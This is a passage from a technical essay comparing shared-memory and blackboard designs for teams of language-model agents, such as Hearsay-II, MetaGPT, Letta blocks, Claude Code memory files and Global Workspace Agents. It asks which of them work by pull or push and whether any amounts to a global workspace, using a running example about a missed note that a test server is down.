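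In another of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments, agents planning a trip had to remember five facts that were no longer in the visible conversation. Over 20 runs, the store kept all 244 records that the agents wrote, but each agent searched it only once, for eight records. Some of the results were duplicates or incidental details, and the agents missed 18 facts that were in the store. Khan and Lipizzi therefore don't count this store as extended working memory, despite its speed. They reserve the term for the arrangement in which the program checks the store before every action.

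Even that arrangement is not a workspace. Its lookup checks whether the agent has already taken a similar action, and the result affects only whether the agent proceeds. The date-parser agent would not learn about the server from it. Khan and Lipizzi use "working memory" for a functional role in an agent. They do not claim that the agent has the attentional selection found in people, and they make no claim about experience.

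Lookups that take little compute could still help a developer build something closer to a workspace. An agent that can run hundreds of them at each step could check for news about servers, passwords and changes of plan, whatever its current task. It would then find the server note in time, provided that the developer had included servers in the checks.

### Verdicts

The table gives a verdict for each variant with the boundary drawn around the team, so each verdict depends on whether information from one agent or module reaches the others.

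| Variant | What determines which records arrive | Would the server note reach the date-parser agent by 2:20? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent calls a search tool | The agent's decision to search and its query | Only if it thinks to ask about the server | Long-term memory |
| A shared store with Smallville's scoring | Similarity to the agent's situation, plus recency and importance | Not in the worked example; a differently worded query might return it | Long-term memory, with selection on the way out |
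| The Concurrent Modular Agent's store | Each module's query, or the date for a few modules | Only if its query matched or it read the latest records | Long-term memory, alongside one-to-one messages |
| MemCo's global memory | Repeated success to get in, then a match with the agent's state, phase and goal | Probably not, since the note would stay local | Long-term memory for general lessons |
| Automatic search by similarity | A query that the software builds from the agent's situation | Only if the situation resembles the note | Long-term memory with system-triggered cued recall |
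| A fast store that a program checks before every action | Similarity to the proposed action | No, unless the program also checks for news about servers | Extended working memory for one function at most |
| Automatic retrieval of all new notes for every agent | The time of writing | Yes, at its next step | Push delivery from a long-term memory; a workspace only if something also selects among the notes |

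## Judging scratchpads, blackboards and pinned notes

A store's delivery rule, meaning who starts a delivery, who receives it, and when, shows whether the store works by pull or push. A developer can't tell from a name such as "blackboard", "scratchpad", "workspace" or "shared memory". Pupils look at a classroom blackboard when they choose to, for example, but the specialist programs in Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system that Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1970s, didn't have to look at theirs because another program watched it for changes and called on them when something concerned them.

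### How Hearsay-II used its blackboard

Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly, according to Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Words such as "till" and "tell", or "rings" and "brings", sound much alike, so the system had to keep many competing guesses about each stretch of sound. Thirteen specialist programs posted these guesses on the blackboard, a shared database with levels ranging from segments of sound to whole phrases.

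The programs took turns in a cycle:

1. Each specialist declared in advance which kinds of change it was interested in.
2. When a program changed the board, a monitor compared the change with these declarations and put the matching specialists in a queue.
3. A queued specialist received pointers to the changes that had triggered it. It could then search the rest of the board to check whether it had anything to contribute, and if so it queued an action.
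4. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting item would be and ran only the one with the highest priority. If that item changed the board, the monitor went to work again.

For example, when one specialist posted a new syllable, it triggered a second specialist that looked up words containing that syllable and typically proposed about 50 for each position. The new syllable also triggered a specialist that rated the credibility of every new or altered guess. The specialist that parsed word sequences did not run, because no sequence had changed.

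The word-finder never had to check for new syllables, so this was not plain pull. Erman and colleagues explain that the declarations replaced constant checking with interruptions, which is more efficient when there are many specialists. It was not a broadcast to all either, because a change reached only the specialists whose declarations it matched, and they ran one at a time. The credibility rater, which any new guess would trigger, came closest to the audience that global workspace theory describes. Specialists also still pulled some information through searches once they were running.

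In Hearsay-II, programs competed for computing time, and the scheduler chose which one would act next. Erman and colleagues call this selective attention, which makes it sound like the competition for a workspace, but that competition selects content for all the processes to receive.

The blackboard recorded the work so far and carried messages that triggered other programs. The database by itself could only keep the record. Without the monitor, a guess would have stayed on the board until some program read it, much like a note in a vector store.

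In a repair team built this way, the monitor would check the server note against the agents' declarations when the login agent wrote it at ten past two. The date-parser agent would not have to search for the note. But somebody would have to declare beforehand that an agent working on dates should receive notes about servers.

### Files that agents open when they choose

Current agent teams use a range of delivery rules, and the one with the least push is a file that agents open when they decide to. Letta's *Shared memory*, documentation from a company that makes software for agents with lasting memories, describes a version built on Git, the system programmers use to track changes to files. Each agent has its own copy of a shared folder. After writing the server note in its copy, the login agent has to commit the change and push it to the central repository. The change must then reach the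 date-parser agent's copy, and that agent must open the file. (A Git "push" is an upload. It puts nothing in any agent's context.)

Letta's software puts the folder's location and the names of its top-level files in each agent's system prompt. The date-parser agent would therefore learn that the test server is down without opening the file if the file were called "test server is down" rather than "notes", and if the software refreshed the list while the agent was working.

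This design is largely meant to keep notes out of the context. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which documents a directory of files for the company's Claude models, recommends that agents read notes back on demand so that the context stays focused on the current task. The receiving agent starts every delivery, and only that agent gets the note. Until an agent opens the file, the server note is in the same state as a long-term memory.

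### Files and lists that agents reread at set points

An instruction to reread the store at certain moments leaves the agent less to decide. When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. The agent gets a list of files with their sizes, then opens those that look relevant. The instruction therefore makes sure that the agent sees the file names, but doesn't guarantee that it reads the files.

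Developers run the tool's file operations on their own storage, so they could give all five agents the same directory. But the date-parser agent started its task at one o'clock, so it could follow the instruction and still miss the server note.

Suppose instead that each agent rereads the whole store every $T$ minutes, and that the timing of news is unrelated to this schedule. The chance that an agent has read a note within $d$ minutes of its appearance is

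$$P(\text{read within } d) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

The date-parser agent's tests fail ten minutes after the login agent writes the note. If the date-parser agent rereads the store every ten minutes, it will have read the note by then. The chance drops to one in three if it rereads every half hour, and to one in six if it rereads every hour.

Having an agent reread the store when a particular event occurs can work better than having it reread at set times. An agent told to reread the store before treating a failed test as a bug would see the server note however long it had been working. Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents depended on a reminder of this kind, which applied just before they submitted an answer.

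Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a shared task list that affects agents mainly when they choose their next task. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent creates tasks and its teammates work through them. An agent that finishes one task can claim the next unclaimed task that isn't waiting for another. A developer could add a task called "restore the test server" and make every task that needs tests depend on it. No agent could then claim those tasks while the server was down, even if it had never read the note. But the date-parser agent already had its task when the server failed, so the list would not have stopped it. Agents also sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, so the list may hold up work for a problem that someone has already fixed.

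Of the three states, latent but recently used content is most like a store that agents reread on schedule, because a signal can revive that content without matching it. The end of a task prompts agents to reread the server note just as it would a note about leap years. The resemblance is only partial, because the brain's temporary traces fade within seconds while a file can last for months.

### Subscriptions

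MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company and revives Hearsay-II's idea of declared interests. Its agents work as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Each agent publishes structured documents, such as requirements or interface designs, in a shared message pool and follows the kinds of message that suit its role. It acts only when it has everything its task depends on.

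Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid one-to-one messages because these complicate the communication network as a team grows. They also decided against sending everything to all agents, because irrelevant details would overload and distract them. Their architect agent relies mainly on the product manager's requirements and much less on the quality-assurance engineer's documents.

It is not entirely clear whether the agent or the pool starts a delivery, since the paper describes agents both as monitoring the pool and as receiving messages from it. An agent can also fetch any message from the pool directly. But for messages an agent follows, its role determines what it gets, so it doesn't have to think of a query. A message is active for the agents that have received it and only stored for the rest.

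Subscriptions are weakest when news comes from an unexpected source. A developer who assigned the repair team's subscriptions by role would have had little reason to make the date-parser agent follow the login agent. A subscription to anything that affects test results would have worked, but the developer would have had to think of it in advance.

In Claude Code, the person or agent writing a note can specify when an agent should get it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes rules that include a file-name pattern and enter the context when the agent reads a matching file. For example, a rule saying that the server is down, with a pattern covering all test files, could reach the next agent to open one. The agent's own activity triggers the delivery, whereas in Hearsay-II a change on the blackboard did. The mechanism is therefore closer to cued recall, except that it relies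 on an exact match on file names rather than a match on meaning.

### The whole board in each agent's prompt

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, use a simpler rule in which every agent that acts gets the entire public board. For each question, the system generates some expert agents and adds them to a standing group. The group includes a planner, a critic, a cleaner that deletes useless messages, and a decider that judges whether the board contains enough for an answer. The system then works in rounds:

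1. A control unit, which is itself a language model, reads the question, the board and the agents' descriptions, and selects the agents for this round.
2. Each selected agent receives the board in its prompt and adds its output to the board.
3. The rounds continue until the decider gives an answer or the system reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the main experiments.

With $q$ for the question, $G$ for the group of agents and $B$ for the contents of the board, one round consists of

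$$\{A_1, \dots, A_j\} = \text{ConU}(q, B, G)$$

$$m_i = \text{Exec}(A_i, B), \qquad B \leftarrow B \cup \{m_i\} \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, j$$

where $\text{ConU}$ is the control unit and $m_i$ is the message from agent $A_i$. The board grows after each message, so agents later in a round also see what earlier ones have just written.

Han and Zhang removed the private memories that language-model agents usually have. An agent instead reads its earlier messages on the board, along with the other agents' messages. Agents that have contradicted one another, however, can argue in private spaces before each posts a new message publicly.

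This is push, because an agent receives notes on every topic without asking. Agents that the control unit leaves out don't receive the board, but they do nothing until their next turn, so no agent acts without receiving it first. For an agent between turns, the board resembles latent but recently used content, because the next call will bring all of it back, whatever its topic. The repair team's agents work in parallel for long stretches, so their software would have to reload the board before every step to get the same benefit.

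This system selects agents and sends them all the content, whereas a workspace selects content and sends it to every agent. Only the cleaner selects among messages, by deleting some of them.

Han and Zhang tested the system on six sets of questions in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using two older open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which they assigned to agents at random. Average accuracy was 81.7%, slightly ahead of the best rival in the main comparison, a debate system called ChatEval (80.6%), and of Qwen working alone with step-by-step reasoning (80.1%). On 500 mathematics problems, whether a team did better than a single agent depended on the model. An all-Qwen team scored 78.6%, compared with 76.4% for Qwen alone, but an all-Llama team scored 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for Llama alone. The mixed team scored 72.8%, below Qwen alone.

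In another experiment, which is more relevant to broadcasting, Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let the agents decide whether to respond to the board. Presumably, every agent then had to read the board in every round. The table gives the accuracy and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes.

| Question set | Accuracy with control unit | Accuracy without | Tokens with control unit | Tokens without |
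|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.2% | 85.5% | 5.1 million | 18.8 million |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 3.0 million | 13.3 million |
| MATH (mathematics) | 72.6% | 72.8% | 4.7 million | 13.9 million |

Involving every agent took roughly three to four and a half times as many tokens and made almost no difference to accuracy. This is a reasonable argument for choosing receivers when the work is a self-contained question, because a control unit can choose fairly well whether a critic or a planner should go next. The argument is weaker for teams like the one repairing the program, where no control unit could have predicted at ten past two which agent was about to run tests.

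Deleting messages seems to help a little. When the cleaner marked redundant messages but left them on the board, accuracy fell on three question sets, by the equivalent of 8 of the 500 mathematics problems and 9 of the 1,140 general-knowledge questions. Han and Zhang list as a limitation that they did not compare the shared board with private memories, so their results can't show whether replacing private memories with a board improved anything.

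Other recent blackboard systems are also designed mainly to choose the next action. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, argue that such systems lack a principled way to divide a limited budget among competing strategies. In their system for writing competition programs, a tree search picks the next step, such as generating a test or repairing the code, and the corresponding agent reads the board and writes to it. The tree search does much the same job as Hearsay-II's scheduler.

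### Notes pinned in every context

Letta uses the title "Shared memory" for a second design with a very different delivery rule. This design uses memory blocks, which are pieces of text that the software keeps in an agent's context. A developer can attach the same block to several agents, and when one of them edits it, all the others see the change immediately, which in practice means at their next step, since a model can't take in new text halfway through an output.

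Letta recommends these blocks for "broadcasting information", and its tutorial *Shared Memory* calls a shared block a "common workspace". These names fit the delivery rule fairly well, but the company's wording is less reliable elsewhere. Letta's *Shared Archival Memory* contrasts blocks, which are always in the context, with archives, which agents have to search. Yet it describes changes to an archive as immediately visible to all agents, which can only mean that agents would find them if they searched.

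If all five agents share a block and the login agent adds the server note to it, the note is in the date-parser agent's context before that agent's tests fail. As soon as an agent edits the block, the system starts delivering the change to every agent that has the block. If we count each agent as one receiver, the note is active and broadcast.

A block has a character limit, and *programming agent memory*, a course lesson on Letta's software, explains that the prompt also shows how much of the limit the text has used. Limited space is part of what makes a workspace, but the notes in a block don't compete for it. Letta lists an exceeded limit among the reasons agents may not see an update, so a block full of old notes could keep out an urgent new one. Letta suggests raising the limit, archiving old content or having an agent summarise the block from time to time. An agent that summarised the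 block with the team's current goals in mind would do some of the selecting that a workspace does.

Pinning also spreads mistakes quickly. Agents can safely add text to a block at the same time, but if two of them rewrite the whole block, the later version replaces the earlier one. The agent writing documentation might tidy the block using a copy it read at 2:09. Its version would remove the server note from all five contexts, even though no agent had decided that the note was out of date.

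Each teammate in a Claude Code team starts with the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, pinned in its context. According to Anthropic's support site, the software reads the file at the start of a session and doesn't reread it on each turn. A later edit appears only when the conversation is compacted, when the user opens the file with a particular command, or in the next session. If the login agent added the server note to CLAUDE.md, its four teammates would probably keep working from the old version. A developer who found the file in every context might wrongly conclude that edits to it are broadcast to all the agents.

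Anthropic's software delivers messages between teammates automatically while they work, so the recipient doesn't have to check for them. Each message goes to one named teammate, so an agent that wants to reach everyone has to message each one separately. The login agent could get the note to the whole team with four messages, but only if it realised that all four teammates needed it. A teammate that joined at a quarter past two would still miss the note unless somebody passed it on, whereas an agent that receives a shared block gets the block's current text.

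### A store that outgrows the prompt

A store can change kind without any change to its name or format. In Claude Code, the agent also writes notes for itself in a folder called auto memory, which all the working copies of a repository share. Suppose that five sessions, each with its own working copy, use one such folder. At the start of a session, according to Anthropic, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. *How Claude Code Memory Works*, a guide for users, specifies that this applies to the main file, MEMORY.md, and that loading stops at whichever limit comes first. (The size limit takes over when lines average more than about 125 characters.)

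While the file is short, every new session starts with all of it in context. After that, for a file of $n$ lines that stays within the size limit per line, the share that arrives unasked is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{200}{n}\right)$$

At 400 lines it is half, and at 2,000 lines a tenth. An agent has to open the file to get the rest.

Which notes drop out of the prompt depends on where agents add new ones. If they add notes at the end, the newest are the first left out. The server note could land on line 201 while notes from last year stayed in every context. If agents add notes at the top, a note on line 180 drops out once they add 21 lines above it. New content then displaces old, as it does in a workspace, but only a note's position determines whether it stays, so a trivial new note can displace an important old one.

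The guide adds that Claude deals with the limit by using the main file as an index and moving longer notes to separate files, which it opens as needed. The store then combines a pinned index with a long-term memory, and a developer has to judge the two separately.

Letta's *MemFS* describes the memory that each agent keeps for itself, where the folder structure determines what is always in the prompt. Files at the top level go into the prompt on every turn, while folders with their own index stay out until the agent needs them. Moving a file between these levels changes whether it is always in the prompt without changing its text. Agents can reorganise the files as they learn what should stay in context, and Letta's *Memory & dreaming* recommends an audit command for memories that have grown too large. Agents find the files outside the prompt by browsing or with ordinary file search. Developers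 can also install an extension that searches by meaning, which makes these files work much like a vector store.

A test of a growing store is therefore valid only for the store's size at the time. A planted note that reached every new session when the file had 50 lines may reach none when it has 500. It makes sense to repeat the test as the file grows, planting the note wherever the agents normally add new ones.

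The table lists the designs roughly from least to most push, except for the last row, which combines two of them. Each verdict applies to the team as a single system.

| Design | Who starts delivery | Who receives, and when | Closest state of the content | Does the date-parser agent have the server note by 2:20? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file that agents open at will, such as Letta's Git repository | The receiving agent | That agent, when it opens the file | Long-term | Only if it happens to open the file after 2:10 | Long-term memory |
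| A file or task list that agents reread at set points | The receiving agent, at times the developer has chosen | Each agent, at its own set points | Latent but recently used | Only if a set point falls between 2:10 and 2:20 and it reads the note itself | Long-term memory with scheduled recall |
| Declared interests, as in Hearsay-II and MetaGPT | Mainly the system, when a new entry matches | The programs or agents whose interests match, soon after the entry appears | Active for those that match; long-term for the others | Only if someone declared an interest that covers the note | Selective push from a shared memory |
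| Direct messages between Claude Code teammates | The sender | The teammate it names, without having to check | Active for the recipient | Only if the login agent writes to it | One-to-one push; a broadcast only if the sender writes to everyone |
| An instruction file loaded at the start, such as CLAUDE.md | The system | Every agent, when its session begins | Active for the version loaded; long-term for later edits | Probably not | Broadcast of standing instructions, but not of news |
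| The whole board in the prompt, as in Han and Zhang | The control unit | Each agent it selects, at the start of the agent's turn | Active for selected agents; latent but recently used for the others | Yes, if it starts a turn after 2:10 | Push to every agent that acts, with little selection among contents |
| A pinned block that the system updates for all, as in Letta | The system, when any agent edits the block | Every agent that has the block, at its next step | Active and broadcast | Yes | Broadcast; a workspace only if something also selects what the block holds |
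| A file that loads only up to a limit, such as Claude Code's auto memory | The system for the first part; the agent for the rest | Every session at its start; afterwards, whichever agent opens the file | Active for the part loaded; long-term for the rest | Not if its session began before 2:10, unless it opens the file | Pinned notes while the file is short; mostly long-term memory once it is long |

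## What posting into every context adds and leaves out

A pinned block would have put the server note in the date-parser agent's context before its tests failed, whatever the agent was working on. Pushing notes this way helps in several ways that faster or better search can't. But pushing alone doesn't select which notes to share, so it can fill every context with notes that few agents need.

### What push does that search cannot

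Deciding what to look for can be much harder than finding it. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, discuss reasoning that may need information from any subject, with no limit that anyone could set in advance. Working out why a test failed is like this, since the cause may be the code, the test, a library, the system clock or a server. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that computation can't explain such reasoning, because a mind has far too many beliefs to search. Shanahan and Baars reply that the number of steps needed to search a well-organised collection of $n$ items grows only with $\log_2 n$, so finding one item among a million takes about 20 steps. They think the open question is how people pick out what is relevant to a new problem.

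In a story by Daniel Dennett, a robot in a room with a time bomb checks relevance one item at a time and is still listing the facts it can ignore when the bomb goes off. The proposed solution is a global workspace, which sends its content to all the specialist processes at once. Each process then determines whether the content is relevant to its own work. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, Shanahan describes this as giving the parallel processes responsibility for determining relevance.

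This makes the date-parser agent's job much easier. To search for the server note, it has to guess that a server might explain its failed tests. With the note already in its context, it only has to notice that its tests use the server. The advantage is greatest in unfamiliar situations. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* also places the value of broadcasting there, since isolated modules can manage routine work and the workspace's narrow bandwidth reduces speed and efficiency. A rule about leap years is routine for an agent working on dates, so it will probably search for the rule without help.

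Push can also reach every agent at the same step. In the Conscious Turing Machine, chunks compete through a tree of height $h$. A winning chunk submitted at time $t$ reaches the stage at $t + h$, and all the processors receive it at $t + h + 1$, according to *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*. A binary tree for ten million processors needs at least 24 levels, so the chunk takes at least 25 ticks to arrive. A broadcast can therefore be slower than a lookup, but no processor is left working from older broadcast information than the others.

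*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) warns that agents sharing a store without coordination may read stale information or rely on inconsistent versions of a fact. Suppose the date-parser agent finds the server note at 2:12, but the agent that approves finished code does not. The first disregards its failed tests and submits a correct parser, which the second rejects because of those failures. If both agents had received the note at their next step, they would have agreed about what the failures meant.

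Delivering a message quickly helps little if the sender reports late. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes StreamMA, a system in which each agent passes on each step of its reasoning as soon as it is complete. In the comparison system, each agent waits for the one before it to finish its whole output. If the login agent reported only after finishing the login code, say at three o'clock, the server note would arrive 40 minutes after the date-parser agent's tests had failed.

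Push can also interrupt work. Suppose the login agent had written its note at 2:25, when the date-parser agent was already rewriting the parser. The date-parser agent would have had even less reason to search, because it thought it had found the problem. A pushed note would reach it at its next step, or sooner if software cancelled the step in progress, and it could then stop and restore the old code. Baars thought that conscious attention works this way in people: "Absorption does not protect us from high-priority signals", he wrote in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote.

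Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the functional advantages of the selection-broadcast cycle structure*, propose that repeatedly selecting and broadcasting has three benefits: urgent information gets a quick route, the system can change the order in which its modules work, and it can use past experience to reach decisions faster. They argue from a conceptual model, without experiments, but developers have already borrowed the idea for a problem very like the test server. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) monitors whether an agent's tools are working by using parallel processes that compete and then broadcast, which is all it takes from global workspace theory.

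Finally, with push, an agent can respond even if the sender would not have thought to consult it. Suppose the agent updating the configuration files changed the server's address at 2:05. The login agent doesn't know who caused the failure, and the configuration agent doesn't know that it caused one, so neither would search for the other's notes. If the server note arrives in every context, the configuration agent may recognise its mistake and correct it.

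*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this benefit. Its main agent answers questions from a large collection of files divided among helper agents. When it needs data, it posts a request to all the helpers, and each decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers responded, and together they covered every file the question required. To assign the work directly, the main agent would have had to know in advance what each helper had. Open requests cost about 1.8 times as much per question as direct assignment but produced better answers.

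In this system, only the requests go to every agent. The helpers write their answers on a separate board that only the main agent reads, because Salemi and colleagues didn't want the helpers to influence one another. If the configuration agent had answered the server note on such a board, the date-parser agent would not have received the news that the server was working again.

### Global Workspace Agents

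In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, Shang (2026) designed Global Workspace Agents to replace passive shared memory with an active broadcast. Shang objects that agents in ordinary blackboard designs have to keep checking the shared state to find out what to do next, and that they can't start or interrupt a task unless something outside triggers them or a developer has fixed their order. This is a fair description of a shared file or a plain vector store, but less fair to Hearsay-II, whose monitor called on specialist programs when the board changed.

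Shang also argues that connecting language models to one another isn't enough. Two identical agents that take turns responding to each other soon settle into repetition and easy agreement, because neither has the job of introducing new ideas or judging progress. The proposed architecture therefore gives its agents different roles and runs them in a cycle called a cognitive tick, which has four phases:

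1. Perceive and retrieve. An attention agent reads the short-term memory and any new input, names one to three things worth recalling, and searches a vector store for them.
2. Think. A generator agent writes several candidate thoughts from different angles. A critic agent gives each a score from −5 to +5 and a short assessment.
3. Arbitrate. A meta agent reads the candidates and the criticism and selects one winning thought, $W_t$, which need not have the highest score. It also decides whether the system should reply or think further.
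4. Update and articulate. The system adds the winning thought to short-term memory. If the meta agent has called for a reply, a response agent puts the thought into ordinary language.

The global state at tick $t$ is everything that the generator, critic and meta agents have in common:

$$\mathcal{S}_t = \text{STM}_t \cup \text{INPUT}_t \cup \text{RAG}_t \cup \mathcal{P}_{\text{Self}}$$

$\text{STM}_t$ is the short-term memory, $\text{INPUT}_t$ is the external input, $\text{RAG}_t$ is what the search returned, and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{Self}}$ is a fixed text describing the system's character and aims. If the input were the server note and the failed date tests, the attention agent might retrieve a record of an earlier server failure. The generator might then propose that the parser is wrong, that the server caused the failures, or that the tests are out of date. If the meta agent chose the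 server explanation, it would become $W_t$ and enter the short-term memory for the next tick.

The vector store is the system's long-term memory, which Shang compares to offstage archives. When the short-term memory exceeds a set length, the system extracts decisions and general lessons into the vector store and replaces the rest with a summary. Shang therefore assigns the two kinds of store much the same roles as the earlier verdicts did. An archived record has no effect until the attention agent's search returns it. Three agents, however, receive the short-term memory at every tick without searching, and the attention agent reads it before searching the archive.

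To prevent repetition, the system estimates how varied its recent thoughts are. It measures how close a thought is to several clusters of meaning, converts the distances into probabilities $p(x_k)$ and calculates their entropy, $H(W) = -\sum_k p(x_k) \log p(x_k)$. Low entropy raises the generator's temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha e^{-\beta H(W)}$$

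This measure could count a new thought on a clear topic as a sign of stagnation. The probabilities describe how clearly one thought belongs to one cluster, so such a thought could have low entropy.

Shang reports no experiments, so the paper has no measurements of whether the architecture solves problems better than a shared file would, or whether the entropy rule prevents deadlocks as intended.

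### Simultaneous delivery or a sequence of calls

Shang says the broadcast goes to all connected agents, each of which continuously evaluates the global state and responds when its expertise is needed. The published algorithm instead calls the agents one at a time in a fixed order, and none of them decides whether to take part.

| Agent | What it receives | When the software calls it |
|---|---|---|
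| Attention | Short-term memory, input and the fixed self-description | First in every tick |
| Generator | The full global state, including retrieved memories | After the search |
| Critic | The global state and the candidate thoughts | After the generator |
| Meta | The global state, the candidates and the criticism | After the critic |
| Response | The outside input and the winning thought only | After the meta agent, if it has called for a reply |

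The winning thought enters short-term memory, and the first four agents all receive it during the next tick without requesting it. This is the nearest thing to a broadcast, though no step delivers content to several agents at once. The four agents receive the thought one after another, but the software doesn't change short-term memory between their turns, so they all work from the same version. This provides much of the consistency that simultaneous delivery would.

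The other benefits of push are mostly missing. The system accepts new outside input only after it has replied, so if the server failed while the agents were still thinking, they wouldn't find out until they had finished. An unexpected specialist couldn't respond either, because the order of calls is fixed and a single generator writes all the candidates. Using the design for the repair team would mean replacing that generator with the five agents, running them in parallel, and accepting new input at every tick.

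*CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to simultaneous delivery. It is a working version of the Conscious Turing Machine, built by a team that includes Lenore and Manuel Blum. All the processors run in parallel, and each submits a chunk containing a short message, questions for other processors and a score. The software picks one chunk at random, with better odds for higher scores, and writes it into every processor's private memory before the next round. The processor that submitted the winning chunk also forms direct links with others that scored well, and linked processors can then answer one another's questions.

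In a departure from the theory, if the winning score is above a threshold, the software returns the winning chunk as its answer and stops, so the processors never receive the highest-scoring chunks. The scoring rule might also give the note about the broken server a low score. It adds the chunk's relevance to the question, the processor's confidence, and surprise, but gives surprise only a fifth of the weight of each of the others. The note would probably be surprising, but might look irrelevant to a question about dates.

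### Why a mailing list is not a workspace

A mailing list delivers every message to every subscriber, including people who had no reason to ask for it, so an unexpected expert may well reply. But it sends whatever anyone posts, so messages don't compete to be sent, and the list itself never combines two messages or withdraws an outdated one.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, make the same point about a message bus, software that carries messages between programs. They hold that it lacks the defining features of a global workspace unless contents compete for limited capacity and the system broadcasts the winner. They take as their model LIDA, the successor to IDA. LIDA also learns from the results of its broadcasts what to admit in future. By this standard, they credit Global Workspace Agents with a limited state, selection, broadcast and a way for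 proposals to return to the workspace, but find no learning from outcomes. They call this assessment provisional, and it seems generous about the broadcast, given the fixed sequence of calls.

If the repair team's agents post 40 messages in an hour, each agent has to decide for itself which ones deserve attention. The date-parser agent may act on the server note while the agent approving code overlooks it, even though both have it in their contexts. A workspace selects once for all the agents. In Yu and colleagues' test of sarcasm detection, removing the competition from their system lowered its score by 5.6 points and removing the broadcast lowered it by 3.5, so selection contributed at least as much as delivery on that task.

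Selecting a note and putting it in an agent's context doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. He and Wu closed off the other routes for information in their small model because a trained model can otherwise bypass its broadcast. A repair agent has many other routes, including its own files and test results, and may rely on them instead of the server note.

### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's redesigned agent

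Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose an improvement on the Smallville agents that shows how much a workspace needs besides posting into every context. Their agent replaces the single memory stream with a central workspace and three modules that work in parallel. A perception module rates observations by their likely relevance to the agent's future thinking. A belief module rates beliefs by importance and draws general conclusions from them, and a desire-and-plan module does the same for desires.

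A competition function periodically selects 50 items from the three modules, and only these can enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions. The other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest on the same kind of score used for memories in Smallville. The module's own rating provides what psychologists call bottom-up attention, and relevance to the current situation provides top-down attention.

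The workspace then selects which salient perceptions to store as beliefs, forms detailed plans, tries to make them coherent, and chooses actions. It sends the results back to the belief and desire-and-plan modules but not to the perception module, an omission that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's broadcast condition allows.

They add a refresh function to address the worry that a workspace has to maintain its contents actively. Each time the competition runs, it scores the existing contents and discards those below a threshold, such as the median score of the newly chosen items. For anyone who thinks a workspace must have a fixed capacity, they offer a stricter version that ranks the old contents and the 50 new items together and keeps the top 50.

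| Part of the design | What it does | Would push alone do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Three parallel modules | Produce and rate candidates from different kinds of information | No; push needs only a sender |
| Competition function | Chooses 50 items and holds the rest back | No |
| Central workspace | Combines items into plans and checks that they are coherent | No |
| Refresh function | Removes items that no longer score well | No |
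| Broadcast back to the modules | Sends results to modules that have not asked for them | Yes |

The ten places for perceptions would help with the server note. In the earlier example, Smallville's scoring left the note out of the prompt because it had little to do with dates. Here a salient observation doesn't have to match the current task, so the note could get one of these places because a server failure matters to many kinds of work.

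The refresh function could then remove the server note too soon. It scores contents partly by relevance to the agent's situation, and the note had the lowest score of the three records in the earlier example, below their median. To stay in the workspace, the note would have to be selected again for one of the ten perception places. A team could avoid this by measuring relevance to the whole team's goal of a working program, since a broken test server affects that goal even if it has nothing to do with leap years.

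### How large a workspace can be

The stricter refresh function is optional because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't believe a workspace needs a fixed capacity. In their thought experiment, a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand becomes "superconscious" rather than unconscious. They add that a system with an arbitrarily large workspace could still share information efficiently, form useful combined representations and pay attention selectively.

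Butlin and colleagues take the opposing view, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. They require the workspace to have less capacity than the modules that feed it have combined. This bottleneck lets modules share information more efficiently than if every module interacted with every other, and it forces the system to learn compact representations that combine several kinds of input. It also makes attention necessary, because something has to select what enters the workspace. Baars's wording is stricter. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes him as describing a fleeting memory in which "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment".

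The thought experiment is persuasive against a limit of seven items, but it doesn't refute Butlin and colleagues' condition, which limits the workspace relative to what the modules hold. A person with ten thousand items in working memory would presumably still have far more in perception and long-term memory, so the workspace would still be a bottleneck. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also require representations to compete to enter through a bottleneck. The two sides therefore disagree less about selection than their argument over capacity makes it seem.

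The thought experiment is also about which beings are conscious, and it leaves open how well a very large workspace would coordinate anything. If a team of agents had ten thousand notes of 300 tokens each, push would put three million tokens in every context. Even if the contexts had room, every agent would have to find the server note among 9,999 others, which is the problem push was supposed to solve.

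### What push costs

Suppose that $n$ agents each post $p$ tokens at every step, and the software adds every post to every context. After $T$ steps, each context has grown by $npT$ tokens. With ten agents and posts of 300 tokens, that is 3,000 tokens per step and

$$10 \times 300 \times 50 = 150{,}000$$

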